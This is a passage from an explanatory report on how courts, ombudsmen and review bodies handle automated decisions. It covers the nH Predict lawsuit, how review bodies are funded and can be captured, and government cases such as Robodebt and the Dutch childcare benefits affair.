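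The 0.2% is a poor fit because it comes from plans sold on the federal marketplace, and patients appeal more in Medicare Advantage. The plaintiffs now have better evidence on reversals than when they sued. According to the inspector general's June 2024 figures, 97% of appeals against naviHealth's nursing facility denials succeeded. If patients appealed 18% of those denials, the average across insurers, then insurers reversed at least 17% of them. That is more useful than the 90%, though it still includes reversals that resulted from new documents.

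Even an accurate figure for wrong denials would not measure the model's error rate. nH Predict estimates the length of a stay, so its accuracy depends on how close its estimates are to the care patients turn out to need, including patients whose care the insurer approved in full. An employee might refuse care for reasons unrelated to the estimate, or follow a bad estimate and still reach the right decision. The complaint's reversal figures do not separate denials that relied on nH Predict from other denials.

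Decisions by administrative law judges, who hear the third stage of a Medicare Advantage appeal, do not support the 90% figure either. HHS OIG found that these judges overturned 27% of the denials they decided between 2014 and 2016. The plaintiffs might answer that UnitedHealth usually gives up before a judge rules, as their complaint alleges. The inspector general's count leaves out cases that ended without a decision on the merits.

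The plaintiffs' own histories show why reversals are a poor test of error. Glennette Kell could not walk after leg surgery when UnitedHealth ended her nursing facility cover in September 2023. An outside reviewer restored the cover, but the insurer had issued a second refusal the day before. The reviewer upheld a later refusal in October, and Kell paid about $10,000. Carol Clemens lost her appeal in December 2023 and went home, where she fell. Within a week she was in hospital with a severe brain bleed. If a reversal proves that a denial was wrong, then the rulings against Kell and Clemens prove that the upheld denials were right, which the plaintiffs reject.

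UnitedHealth Group denies the 90% claim in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, saying the reversal figure appears to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market rather than for its own plans. Its objection to the inference is stronger than its objection to the figure, since it reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials in June 2024. A company spokesperson also said the software is "used as a guide" to the help a patient may need and does not decide coverage, according to Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

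The court has not tested either account. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as the rules require at that stage. Patients must normally complete every level of the Medicare appeals process before they sue. The judge excused these plaintiffs, none of whom had done so, because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final level. The judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to go forward.

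Those two claims may not depend on any error rate. UnitedHealth stated in its insurance documents that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions on care. If the plaintiffs show that software made them instead, they could establish a breach even if most denials were medically sound. The number of wrong denials might still affect the damages.

The case has since moved slowly through the exchange of evidence. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce all or part of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had asked for. With internal records, experts could draw a random sample of naviHealth's decisions and have doctors judge them without seeing the software's estimate. This would measure the error rate much more closely than any count of appeals. On 1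 September, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for later steps. The latest filing on Georgetown Law's case tracker is another scheduling order, dated 18 September. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may represent other patients or how accurate nH Predict is.

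## Review bodies compared by who appoints and who pays them

Many bodies that review individual cases depend on the organisations or people whose cases they decide for their income, a steady supply of disputes, or both. The inspector general's auditors, by contrast, did not need Medicare Advantage insurers to hire them again.

### Four parts of independence

A review body's independence depends partly on who appoints its reviewers, which may be a neutral authority or one of the parties. It also depends on who pays the body, because some payers can take their business elsewhere after a ruling they dislike. The body also needs access to information, which it may have the power to demand or may have to request from the organisation under review. Its reviewers should not have to defer to the first decision or have ties to the people who made it.

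Peter Lund's review organisation is weak on the first two counts because his plan hired it, pays it and can choose not to renew its contract. Federal rules reduce the danger by requiring the plan to rotate cases among review organisations and by banning rewards for upholding denials. The organisation does better on the other two counts because it can rule against a plan that sends its file late and decides the case afresh.

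Appeals Centre Europe has nearly the opposite profile. Meta cannot choose or drop it, but Meta holds the posts the centre needs to see. Britain's First-tier Tribunal is strong on all four, although the government that funds it is also the opposing party in every benefit appeal.

Automation makes access to information more important, because the only record of why a program closed an account may be on the company's servers.

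### What a review costs and who pays

The main funding models differ in who picks the body as well as in who pays.

| Funding model | Example | Who picks the body | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | UK First-tier Tribunal, benefit appeals | Parliament, by statute | Taxpayers |
| Industry levy plus case fee | UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Parliament, by statute | All regulated firms through the levy, and £650 a case from the firm complained about (2025–26) |
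| State contract | California health plan reviews | The state | Health plans; $670 or $726 for one doctor, depending on the contractor (2026) |
| Insurer pays, with rotation | Lund's review organisation | The insurer picks several and rotates cases | The insurer, at a contract price; the patient pays at most $25 |
| Platform pays | Appeals Centre Europe | The user | The platform; €95 a case when the centre opened |
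| Complainant pays | Domain-name arbitration at WIPO | The complainant | The complainant; $1,500 for one panellist, $4,000 for three |
| Loser pays | US arbitration of surprise medical bills | The two sides, or the government if they disagree | $115 from each side, and the arbitrator's fee of $200 to $840 from the loser (2025) |

A tax-funded review body does not depend on the parties for money, but it can still face political pressure. Ministers set its budget, and officials may try to influence its findings, as Australian departments did when an ombudsman examined their automated debt scheme.

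The Financial Ombudsman Service is funded by the industry but does not have to please any one firm. Every firm in its jurisdiction pays an annual levy, and in 2025–26 firms also paid £650 for each complaint after their third that year, whether they won or lost. The law requires firms to belong, so they cannot leave. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates them, appoints the service's board.

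A flat fee of £650 can make it cheaper for a bank to pay a £200 complaint than to contest it, even if the bank believes it did nothing wrong. Companies that bring complaints on customers' behalf could exploit this, since 1,000 weak complaints could cost a bank £650,000 and the company nothing. Since April 2025 the service has charged these professional representatives £250 a case after their first ten in a year. If the customer loses, the representative pays the full £250 and the bank pays £475. If the customer wins, the representative pays £75 and the bank pays £650. The service receives £725 either way, so the charge discourages weak complaints without giving the ombudsman a financial stake in the result.

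The service's income still depends on how many complaints it receives. It received 285,640 complaints from UK consumers in the year to 8 July 2025, up from around 175,000 the year before, according to Financial Institutions News' *FOS publishes 2024/25 ADR report*. The government can also change the rules the service uses to decide complaints. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed requiring the ombudsman to treat a firm as having acted fairly if it had followed the regulator's relevant rules.

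California separates insurers from reviewers through a state contract. The California Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates managed care, hires the contractors and is itself funded by assessments on health plans, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Its *Notice of Rate Changes for Independent Medical Reviews* (2025) lists what Maximus, a large government contractor, charges in 2026: $726 for one doctor's review of medical necessity and $2,607 for three doctors' review of an experimental treatment. These fees do not depend on the ruling, but Maximus earns only $286 if a case ends after the records arrive and before a reviewer has it.

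Making the loser pay discourages weak cases on both sides, but it suits businesses better than patients. Lund was disputing $10,500 and might have risked an $840 fee, but a patient denied a $300 scan would not.

### Two routes to capture

A review body that depends on repeated payments from one party can come to favour that party. Suppose a review organisation handles 200 cases a year for one health plan at $700 each, earning $140,000. If a reputation for siding with patients raised its chance of losing the contract from 5% to 15%, the expected cost would be $14,000 a year, the income from 20 cases. Lund cannot offset that, because he will probably never need another review. The organisation's managers could notice this incentive without any threat from the plan.

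Competition between review bodies can also favour the party that chooses between them, even if every reviewer is honest. For example, two bodies might apply the same rules, but one reads them a little more generously and finds for complainants 80% of the time, compared with 60% at the other. If complainants choose, most will go to the more generous body, and the other may have to close. The system as a whole then becomes more favourable to complainants, although no reviewer has changed their mind. If the organisations under complaint choose, the system shifts in their favour instead.

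### Domain names and the complainant's choice

The best-documented case of forum competition involves disputes over internet addresses. In 1999 ICANN, the non-profit body that manages the domain name system, adopted a policy for disputes between trademark owners and people who registered similar names. The trademark owner must prove that the name is confusingly similar to the mark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith. If the owner proves all three, a panel can transfer the name. The trademark owner chooses which approved provider hears the case and normally pays.

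Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, examined all 3,094 domain name dispute decisions made by 7 July 2001. He reported in *Fair.com?* (2001) that 90% of complainants chose the two providers whose panels found for complainants most often. These were the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, and the National Arbitration Forum (NAF), an American company. Complainants won 82.2% of cases at WIPO and 82.9% at NAF, according to Pinsent Masons' *Study says domain name disputes are unfair*.

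Geist also found that complainants won 83% of cases before a single panellist, whom the provider picks, but 60% before three panellists, whom the parties help to pick. Six people decided 512 of the NAF's 966 single-panellist cases and found for the complainant in 94% of them, according to Geist's summary, *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased* (2001).

Critics replied that the comparison mixed contested cases with those in which the registrant never answered. In an update covering 4,332 decisions, Geist (2002), in *Domain Dispute Bias Goes From Bad to Worse*, separated the two:

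| Provider | Complainants' win rate when the registrant did not respond | Complainants' win rate in contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| NAF | 98% | 69% |
| WIPO | 92% | 70% |
| eResolution (Montreal) | 79% | 50% |

The gap remained, but the providers may also have received different disputes. Milton Mueller of Syracuse University found some evidence of this in *Success by Default* (2002). He reported that 86% of WIPO's complaints relied on registered trademarks, compared with 63% of eResolution's. Registered marks make complaints stronger, and panels dismissed 29% of contested cases that relied on them and, on average, about 44% of the rest. If that were the only difference between the providers, complainants would have lost roughly 31% of contested cases at WIPO and 35% at eResolution. They actually lost 30% and 50%. The type of trademark therefore explains perhaps 4 of the 20 percentage points,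 though the disputes may have differed in other ways that Mueller did not record.

eResolution had its own explanation. It suggested that its online form made it easier for registrants to respond, so more of its cases were contested, as Pinsent Masons' *Domain name dispute body pulls out blaming WIPO* reports. That could account for a lower overall win rate. It is a poor explanation for the gap within contested cases, because an easy form should attract some registrants with weak defences, and complainants ought to beat them.

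Undefended cases give the clearest sign that the providers applied different standards. NAF panels regularly inferred from a registrant's silence that the allegations were true, and Mueller found that complainants won 99% of these cases there. This reading of the rules favoured complainants, who chose the provider. eResolution's panels required proof even when the registrant did not respond, and those registrants kept their names 22% of the time. Mueller estimated that about a quarter of all undefended cases contained no solid evidence of bad faith apart from the registrant's silence.

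The gap between single panellists and panels of three is weaker evidence, because a registrant had to pay about $1,500 extra for a three-member panel and few would do so for a hopeless case. There may also be an innocent explanation for the six NAF panellists' heavy caseloads. The NAF told ICANN that some panellists were far more available than others and that some refused most cases, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO panelist selection numbers are very different from National Arbitration Forum*. Even so, cases remained concentrated. Geist's *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation* (2010) describes a later study by Zak Muscovitch, which found that one panellist had handled nearly a tenth of almost 10,000 cases.

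eResolution stopped taking new cases in late 2001 because its fees no longer covered its costs. By early 2002 WIPO and the NAF had about 95% of the market.

Researchers have since studied whether complainants chose providers by win rate. Kesan and Gallo (2005), in *The Market for Private Dispute Resolution Services*, found that speed and past success both influenced the choice in the early years. The largest study, *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2026), covers 90,153 decisions in English up to August 2024. It focuses on complainants' lawyers, who file far more often than any trademark owner. Of 291 law firms and other representatives that kept switching between providers, 169 were more likely to choose a provider where they had won more often. Those 169, together with 62 that changed provider straight after a loss, handled about 30% of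 all the disputes.

That 30% is best read as an upper limit. It includes every dispute the alternating firms filed, though some of their choices must have had other reasons, and the average correlation was moderate, at 0.35. The model that estimated each firm's choices also used past win rates as an input, which makes some correlation more likely. Still, chance alone would have produced far fewer than 169 positive results.

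Personal conflicts of interest were rare. Adjibi and colleagues checked the busiest panellists and found only nine disputes in which the panellist's law firm later represented the complainant. A rule against such conflicts would not have helped eResolution, whose problem was a lack of customers.

### Canadian banks and the respondent's choice

In Canada, banks rather than their customers chose the body that reviewed complaints. From 1996 they all used one national ombudsman, now called the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments (OBSI). Royal Bank replaced it with a private firm, ADR Chambers, in 2008. TD Bank followed in 2011 after some well-publicised disagreements with OBSI's rulings, according to the Consumers Council of Canada's *Back to single bank dispute resolution firm*.

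The remaining banks could now threaten to do the same. In a submission about OBSI, Ciach and Geller called its need to compete for banks "compromising". The Consumers Council of Canada reports that in 2020 the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC), which supervises how banks treat customers, doubted that what it called "one-sided competition" benefited consumers. FCAC also worried that letting banks choose made the system look less impartial.

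The government ended banks' choice of external complaints body on 1 November 2024, when OBSI became the only one for federally regulated banks. Six banks had to switch to OBSI, including Royal Bank, TD and Scotiabank, according to FCAC's *Canadians now have a single external complaints body for banking* (2024).

This history is good evidence that a bank will leave a reviewer whose rulings it dislikes. It is much weaker evidence that ADR Chambers ruled more favourably to banks. The two bodies served different banks, with different customers and products, so a difference in their outcomes would prove little. The external bodies also investigated few cases, just over 500 in 2018, when customers made more than 5 million complaints to banks.

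With a single review body, banks cannot threaten to switch to another. But if OBSI became slow or careless, neither banks nor customers could go elsewhere, and only the regulator could correct it.

### Parking charges from number-plate cameras

Britain's private car parks have a similar arrangement for decisions that often start with an automated check. A camera photographs each car's number plate on the way in and out, and software calculates the length of the stay. To send a charge to the registered keeper, the operator needs a name and address from the government's vehicle licensing agency, which supplies them only to members of an accredited trade association.

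There are two such associations. Members of the British Parking Association use Parking on Private Land Appeals (POPLA), which is free for the motorist, and members of the International Parking Community use the Independent Appeals Service (IAS). The operator's choice of association determines which service hears the appeal, so operators can pick their reviewer, much as Canadian banks did, but motorists have no say.

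Motorists have generally won more often at POPLA, with a success rate of around two-fifths, than at the IAS. The POPLA figure includes charges that the operator cancelled instead of defending, so it partly measures how often operators choose not to defend charges. The associations' members also run different kinds of site, and a supermarket with cameras will generate different disputes from a block of flats with a warden. The two associations had separate codes of practice until October 2024, when they adopted a joint code, so different codes are no longer an innocent explanation for any gap in later cases. A fairer comparison would have both services decide the same set of cases.

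The adjudicator's access to information also matters. A common camera error occurs when a driver visits twice in one day and the system misses the first exit and the second entry, so two short visits look like one long stay. An adjudicator who sees only the first and last photographs will uphold the charge, but one who can demand the full log for that number plate may find that there were two visits.

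A 2019 Act allows the government to replace both services with a single one. Ministers published a code of practice in February 2022, withdrew it that June after parking companies challenged it in court, and began consulting on a new one in July 2025.

### One contractor with very different overturn rates

California offers a rare chance to compare review schemes that have used the same organisation, Maximus. Maximus reviews treatment denials for injured workers, whose employers or employers' insurers pay for their care. It also decided the state's health plan reviews, and it accepted new Medicare Advantage cases as the outside reviewer until the end of April 2026.

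| Programme | Who hired Maximus | Who bears the cost | External overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | CMS | The federal government | 3.0% (2022) |
| California workers' compensation | The state's labour department | Employers and their insurers | 10.2% (2025) |
| California health plans | The state's managed care regulator | Health plans | More than half (2019–2023) |

In workers' compensation, Maximus received 201,037 applications in 2025 and issued 152,351 decision letters, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026). The overturn rate was lower than the 12.7% recorded in 2024. The health plan programme closed 5,204 reviews in 2024, and about 73% of the members who requested one received the treatment. That 73% may include cases in which the plan reversed its decision before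 a ruling.

Funding is unlikely to explain the gap between the two Californian programmes. In both, a state department hires the contractor and the organisations that refused the care pay the cost, so dependence on payers should lower both rates.

Workers' compensation reviewers and health plan reviewers apply different legal standards. A workers' compensation reviewer must apply the state's treatment guidelines, which the insurer's own doctor has already applied, and may look to other evidence, in a set order, only if the guidelines do not cover the condition or treatment. A health plan reviewer can consider the patient's particular needs along with published research, professional standards and expert opinion, and so has more room to disagree with the plan.

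The cases differ even more. Young and Bullis (2026) explain in *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes* that missing a 30-day deadline normally ends a workers' compensation dispute, and that some lawyers sent in virtually every denial in the programme's early years. In 2025, 81 doctors still accounted for 42% of the disputes decided. Nearly one review in eight concerned a reduction, usually in the number of visits or pills, rather than a full refusal. By contrast, about one in 5,800 members of plans under the managed care regulator obtained a review in 2024, and people who go to that trouble probably have stronger cases.

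The type of treatment cannot explain the gap. Drugs make up the largest group of workers' compensation disputes and have a low overturn rate of about 9%. But even the group with the highest rate, which is mostly requests for consultations, reaches only about 20%.

Young and Bullis work for an institute of insurers and self-insured employers, and they take the low overturn rate as confirmation that insurers' doctors are right nearly 90% of the time. Their data support only the narrower claim that those doctors usually follow the state's guidelines. If the guidelines are too strict for some patients, both the insurer's doctor and the outside reviewer will refuse those patients.

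A contractor could also adjust its rulings to what each government client seems to want, and overturn rates alone cannot rule this out. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, reports that some providers complained that Maximus frequently sided with Medicare Advantage plans. It is unclear whether these complaints influenced the change of contractor.

A better test became possible on 1 January 2026, when Maximus began sharing California's health plan reviews with a second company, Managed Medical Review Organization, as the California Department of Managed Health Care announced in *Introduction of a New Independent Medical Review Organization* (2025). The new company charges $670 for a one-doctor review. Both companies apply the same law to disputes from the same plans. If the state assigns cases at random, a lasting difference between their overturn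 rates would come from the reviewers, not the disputes.

### Europe's dispute settlement bodies

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act combines features of these systems in a new way. The user picks the body, as trademark owners do, but the platform pays. Because a platform cannot switch to another body after repeated losses, it has little of the leverage that Canadian banks had over an ombudsman. The risk is that bodies will compete for users, with platforms paying for that competition.

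Lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. A body's fees must be reasonable and no higher than its costs, and it must be financially independent of both platforms and users. A national regulator can withdraw a body's certification. These rules limit the profit from any one case, but a body with few cases still cannot cover its rent and salaries, as happened to eResolution.

Individual users are unlikely to compare win rates before they choose, since most will use a review body at most once. Organisations that file often are more like trademark lawyers. The three hate speech monitoring groups that supply many of Appeals Centre Europe's reviewed disputes win most of them, and they could move elsewhere if their success rate fell.

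Most of the Dublin and Berlin bodies' rulings for users rest on the platform's failure to supply material, much as NAF panels relied on registrants' silence. A registrant may not have been able to afford a defence, but Meta certainly can, so it is fairer to rule against a silent platform than against a silent individual.

There is no good evidence yet that competition has biased these bodies. The Berlin and Dublin bodies overturn decisions at different rates, but this may be because their cases differ. To test for forum shopping, regulators could track whether repeat complainants move towards the bodies where they win most. Assigning cases by rotation, as many American states do, would remove the incentive, but users could no longer choose a body that knows their language or type of dispute.

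A platform's money can also reach a review body outside the fee system. Tech Policy Press (2025) reports that Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the Oversight Board Trust. Meta supplied the trust's money, and the trust funds the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its own moderation decisions. Meta, the largest source of the centre's disputes, therefore indirectly helped to set it up.

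The arrangement weakens Meta's influence because Meta gave the money to a trust and cannot take it back after an unwelcome ruling, and because a start-up grant does not need renewing each year. The centre's record does not suggest favouritism either, since it has made thousands of default decisions against Meta. These decisions are not conclusive, because they do not bind Meta and place little burden on it. A stronger test would compare how often the centre overturns Meta's and TikTok's decisions on similar posts that both companies supplied, and then check whether bodies without such a grant find the same difference.

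## Automated government decisions before tribunals and ombudsmen

Tribunals and public ombudsmen do not need repeat business from the departments whose decisions they review, so they are free from the pressure that Canadian banks could put on their ombudsman. This has not made them reliable reviewers of automated decisions. In three of the four cases below, an unlawful or needlessly harsh system ran for more than two years even though people could appeal or complain to an independent body. In the fourth, one finding by an ombudsman led to new legislation.

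Case histories can trace a decision from the software to the ruling and what the department did next, so they are good evidence of how review fails or succeeds, but they cannot show how often. These four are well known because a court, a parliament or an ombudsman eventually exposed a problem. They do not include systems that reviewers corrected without publicity or faulty systems that nobody has noticed.

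### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings that benefit recipients reported each fortnight with the annual earnings in their tax records. Officials had long investigated mismatches by hand, but from 2016 the government stopped most of this work, and people whose figures did not match had to explain the difference online.

In an invented case, Carla Reyes earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims unemployment benefit for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings for those thirteen fortnights. The tax office has a record of A$26,000 for the year. If Reyes cannot produce old payslips, the system divides that sum by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. At 2016 rates, a person with that income was entitled to almost no benefit, so Reyes would receive a bill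 for about A$6,800. Michigan's MiDAS system sometimes also assumed steady earnings.

People who disputed a debt had to ask for an internal review first and could then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for free. In early 2017 its members began to set aside debts of this kind, because an annual average does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Terry Carney, a law professor who was one of those members, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that the government gamed the system. The tribunal's first tier did not publish its rulings on benefits, whereas an appeal to the second tier would have produced a public decision. The government did not appeal its losses and continued to use averaging on everyone else.

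The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on the scheme in April 2017. The office criticised confusing letters and poor support for claimants but did not settle whether averaging was lawful, and ministers later cited the report to defend the scheme. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014 that averaging would not be consistent with social security law. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, found in July 2023 that the two departments responsible for the scheme had misled the ombudsman's office, held back relevant material and influenced the wording of the 2017 report. The ombudsman could already legally demand documents, but this power is of limited use to an investigator who does not know which documents exist. The commission recommended legally requiring department heads to help with the ombudsman's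 investigations.

The Federal Court finally ended the practice. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a case for Madeleine Masterton, but the government cancelled her debt before a judge could rule. The service then brought a case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid, and the court made a public order to that effect. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month and announced refunds in May 2020.

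The court's reasoning went little further than the tribunal's had more than two years earlier. The main difference was that the government could comply with a tribunal ruling in private and keep using the method. The order in Amato's case was public, and lawyers had already announced a class action for the other people affected.

According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Repayments, cancelled debts and settlements have so far cost the government A$2.4 billion, including a further settlement that the Federal Court approved in June 2026.

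Because the whole method was unlawful, Carney could calculate the share of wrong decisions that reached an outside reviewer, which can almost never be calculated from appeal records. It was about one in 2,000, or roughly 400 debts. At its peak the system raised 20,000 debts a week, so the tribunal's entire Robodebt caseload equalled a few hours of output. Counting the cases took great effort because nobody had labelled them, and staff had to read debt files and look for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings. Doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible, so there is no figure for how many people gave up at that stage.

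In October 2024, Australia replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, whose president can send significant cases to a special panel. Other members must take the panel's rulings into account. The tribunal's leaders can also refer systemic problems to ministers and department heads. A department then has three months to report what it has done.

The first referral, in December 2024, concerned a different fault in how officials had allocated earnings to fortnights. The social services department had already suspended recovery of the affected debts, but the advisory council that received the referral decided not to hold an inquiry. Carney considers the new powers a considerable advance but insufficient, because the tribunal can refer only problems that reach it. If one wrong decision in 2,000 reaches the tribunal, a fault affecting a few hundred people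 may never reach it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays a benefit that covers most of the cost of childcare for working parents. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and checked claims later. From 2013 it scored applications with a risk model trained on earlier cases, and staff examined those with high scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score.

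If a parent who was checked could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parent could prove that she had paid €1,700 of her €2,000 share. She had to repay all €10,000. If the authority had recalculated the benefit on the €11,700 of costs she could prove, she would have owed €250.

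Parents could appeal to a district court and then to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for these disputes. The tax authority did not appoint the Division's judges or pay them by the case. Nevertheless, for most of the 2010s the Division read the law as requiring full repayment. Some district judges ruled for parents, but the Division overturned such rulings, and the lower courts largely adopted its reading. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping the benefits of more than 200 families on weak grounds and recommended compensation, but the families did not receive it for years.

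In October 2019 the Division reversed itself. It held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount and had to weigh the consequences for the family, although the provisions it had previously read as compulsory had not changed. Parliament added hardship relief to the law in 2020. That December, a parliamentary inquiry criticised the courts along with ministers, officials and parliament itself. The government resigned in January 2021, and tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation.

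The Division published an examination of its own record in November 2021 and concluded that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Its judges had believed that the legislature wanted strict enforcement, and each ruling strengthened the precedent for the next. This account comes from the institution under criticism, but it is an admission against its own interest and fits the sequence of rulings. It also suggests that independence from the parties is not enough, since the judges could disagree with the authority but did not because they shared its view of the law.

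Individual appeals were also a poor way to discover bias in the risk model. A judge who asks whether a mother has proof of payment does not learn why the authority checked her rather than someone else. The evidence of unequal treatment was in the pattern across thousands of applications, and the Dutch data protection regulator found it by investigating how the authority used nationality. Carney, summarising research by the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, adds other reasons why review of automated welfare decisions has failed in several countries, including complicated procedures, a lack of legal aid and political pressure to attach strict conditions to benefits.

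### Finland's automated tax assessments

Finland's tax administration used software that applied fixed rules to issue large numbers of assessments without an official looking at the individual case. Taxpayers who thought an assessment was wrong complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who oversees whether public authorities act lawfully.

Deputy Ombudsman Maija Sakslin ruled on the complaints in November 2019. Finland's constitution requires any exercise of public power to have a basis in law and makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their acts. Sakslin found that no sufficiently precise law authorised the automated assessments, and that it was unclear which official was responsible for a decision that no official had made. She also found the information for taxpayers inadequate. An ombudsman in Finland cannot annul an assessment or order an agency to stop using its software,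 so the ruling would have effect only if others acted on it.

Finland's general legislation on automated decisions by public authorities came into force on 1 May 2023. An authority may now automate a decision only if the matter does not need individual judgement and the software follows rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes models that learn their own rules from data. The authority must tell the person that the decision was automated, and the person can normally have an official reconsider it for free. The authority must also document the system and publish its decision to use it. The reconsideration is an internal review, and the legislation did not create a new external reviewer.

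Several features of the Finnish case made success easier. The defect was the same in every assessment, so one ruling on a few complaints covered them all. The facts were not in dispute, because the agency did not deny that software made the decisions. Parliament's constitutional law committee had already raised similar objections to other bills, which added to the pressure on the government. The remedy was also less expensive for Finland, which could keep the software by passing a law, while Australia could not fix Robodebt without giving up the savings and refunding the money.

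Sakslin's finding concerned legal authority and did not establish how many assessments were wrong. Most may have been correct. An appeal over the amount of tax in a correct assessment would have failed, and the constitutional problem would have remained.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians who claim unemployment benefit must usually attend appointments, apply for jobs and do other tasks. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, sets the penalties for those who do not. Private companies that help people find work record missed tasks as demerits. After several demerits a person can enter a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure without a reasonable excuse could end the payment. The person then had to wait four weeks and apply again.

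The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, cancelled payments. An officer considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment immediately. The law required this until April 2022. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the provision, so the officer also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon, for example, might deserve to keep the payment. Neither agency involved changed its software or procedures, so the computer kept cancelling payments as before.

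Between April 2022 and July 2024 the system made 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people. Lawyers from outside the government raised the fault in September 2023 while advising the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) on something else; no tribunal or ombudsman had discovered it. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but did not pause the cancellations until July. Another 45 people lost payments through automated cancellations after the decision to pause. DEWR told the ombudsman in late November and early December 2024, more than a year after the first warning.

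Because the tribunal decides each case afresh, it could have weighed a person's circumstances and restored a payment without finding out whether anyone had weighed them before. Few people were likely to reach the tribunal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) points out that the template cancellation letter gave no detailed reasons and mentioned the right of review in small print at the end. The tribunal also could not review the assessment that moved people into the Penalty Zone, because the law does not treat it as a formal decision. Services Australia carried out 3,820 of these assessments between July and September 2024 and found 51% of the job seekers incapable of meeting the requirements that private companies had set, mostly after the person disclosed new information. A reviewer who sees only the final cancellation therefore misses an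 earlier step at which a large share of cases need correction.

Once the ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation on his own initiative, his office could look beyond the individual files, and it read the emails the agencies exchanged while drafting the 2022 law. Services Australia had asked in April 2021 what the change from "must" to "may" would mean in practice, and DEWR replied that it did not expect processes to change. Within DEWR, the policy staff assumed the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment. Later checks did not catch the error. DEWR could describe tests of whether the software followed its business rules, but could not satisfy the ombudsman that anyone had tested it against the law.

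The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in August 2025 that the cancellations were unlawful and that DEWR had taken far too long to stop them. He made seven recommendations, including that DEWR should not resume these cancellations until it had corrected the system. DEWR had also failed to issue digital protections for job seekers that the 2022 law required. The consulting firm Deloitte, in a review completed in June 2025, could give no assurance that the computer system's decisions were sound.

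DEWR began contacting the affected people in June 2025. Its staff reviewed each case to decide whether the person would have kept the payment if an officer had used the discretion properly, so DEWR did not compensate everyone whose payment it had cancelled unlawfully. By 1 December 2025 staff had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964 people, worth A$936,125 in total, or about A$1,440 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair because people had to reconstruct events from up to three years earlier to prove losses that the government had caused. DEWR's letters did not include the date of the cancellation.

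DEWR argued that its compensation scheme requires proof of actual loss, and the law may leave it little choice. But a person it turned down had lost at least four weeks of income without the decision that Parliament required. Nobody can know with confidence what an officer would have decided in 2022 if the officer had spoken to that person.

DEWR is restarting the remaining parts of the framework in stages. On 26 October 2026 it resumed cancelling payments when people fail to reconnect with employment services within four weeks, and suspending payments when people refuse suitable work. These powers are legally separate from the Penalty Zone cancellations that the ombudsman found unlawful. Those cancellations remain on hold and should return with the other paused powers in early 2027. In DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's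 secretary promised to resume each power only when satisfied that the software and the decisions would comply with the law.

Welfare groups doubt that the safeguards are ready. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, counts more than 80,000 cancellations in one year under the reconnection rule before DEWR paused it. The centre opposes the policy, and its figure includes both lawful and unlawful cancellations. Still, the ombudsman's two investigations concentrated on 964 people, and a similar fault in the reconnection rule could affect many times that number. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) describes the centre's new guide for claimants on how to challenge penalties.

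### Three obstacles for British reviewers

Aysha Alshehri of the University of York studied the difficulties that UK courts, tribunals and ombudsmen face when they review automated decisions. For *Reviewing Grievances of Automated Decisions in UK Administrative Justice* (2025), she collected 53 documents, including judgments, expert evidence, government reports and recordings of court hearings. She labelled each passage that described a difficulty, using labels such as "delay" or "cost", and grouped the labels into three obstacles.

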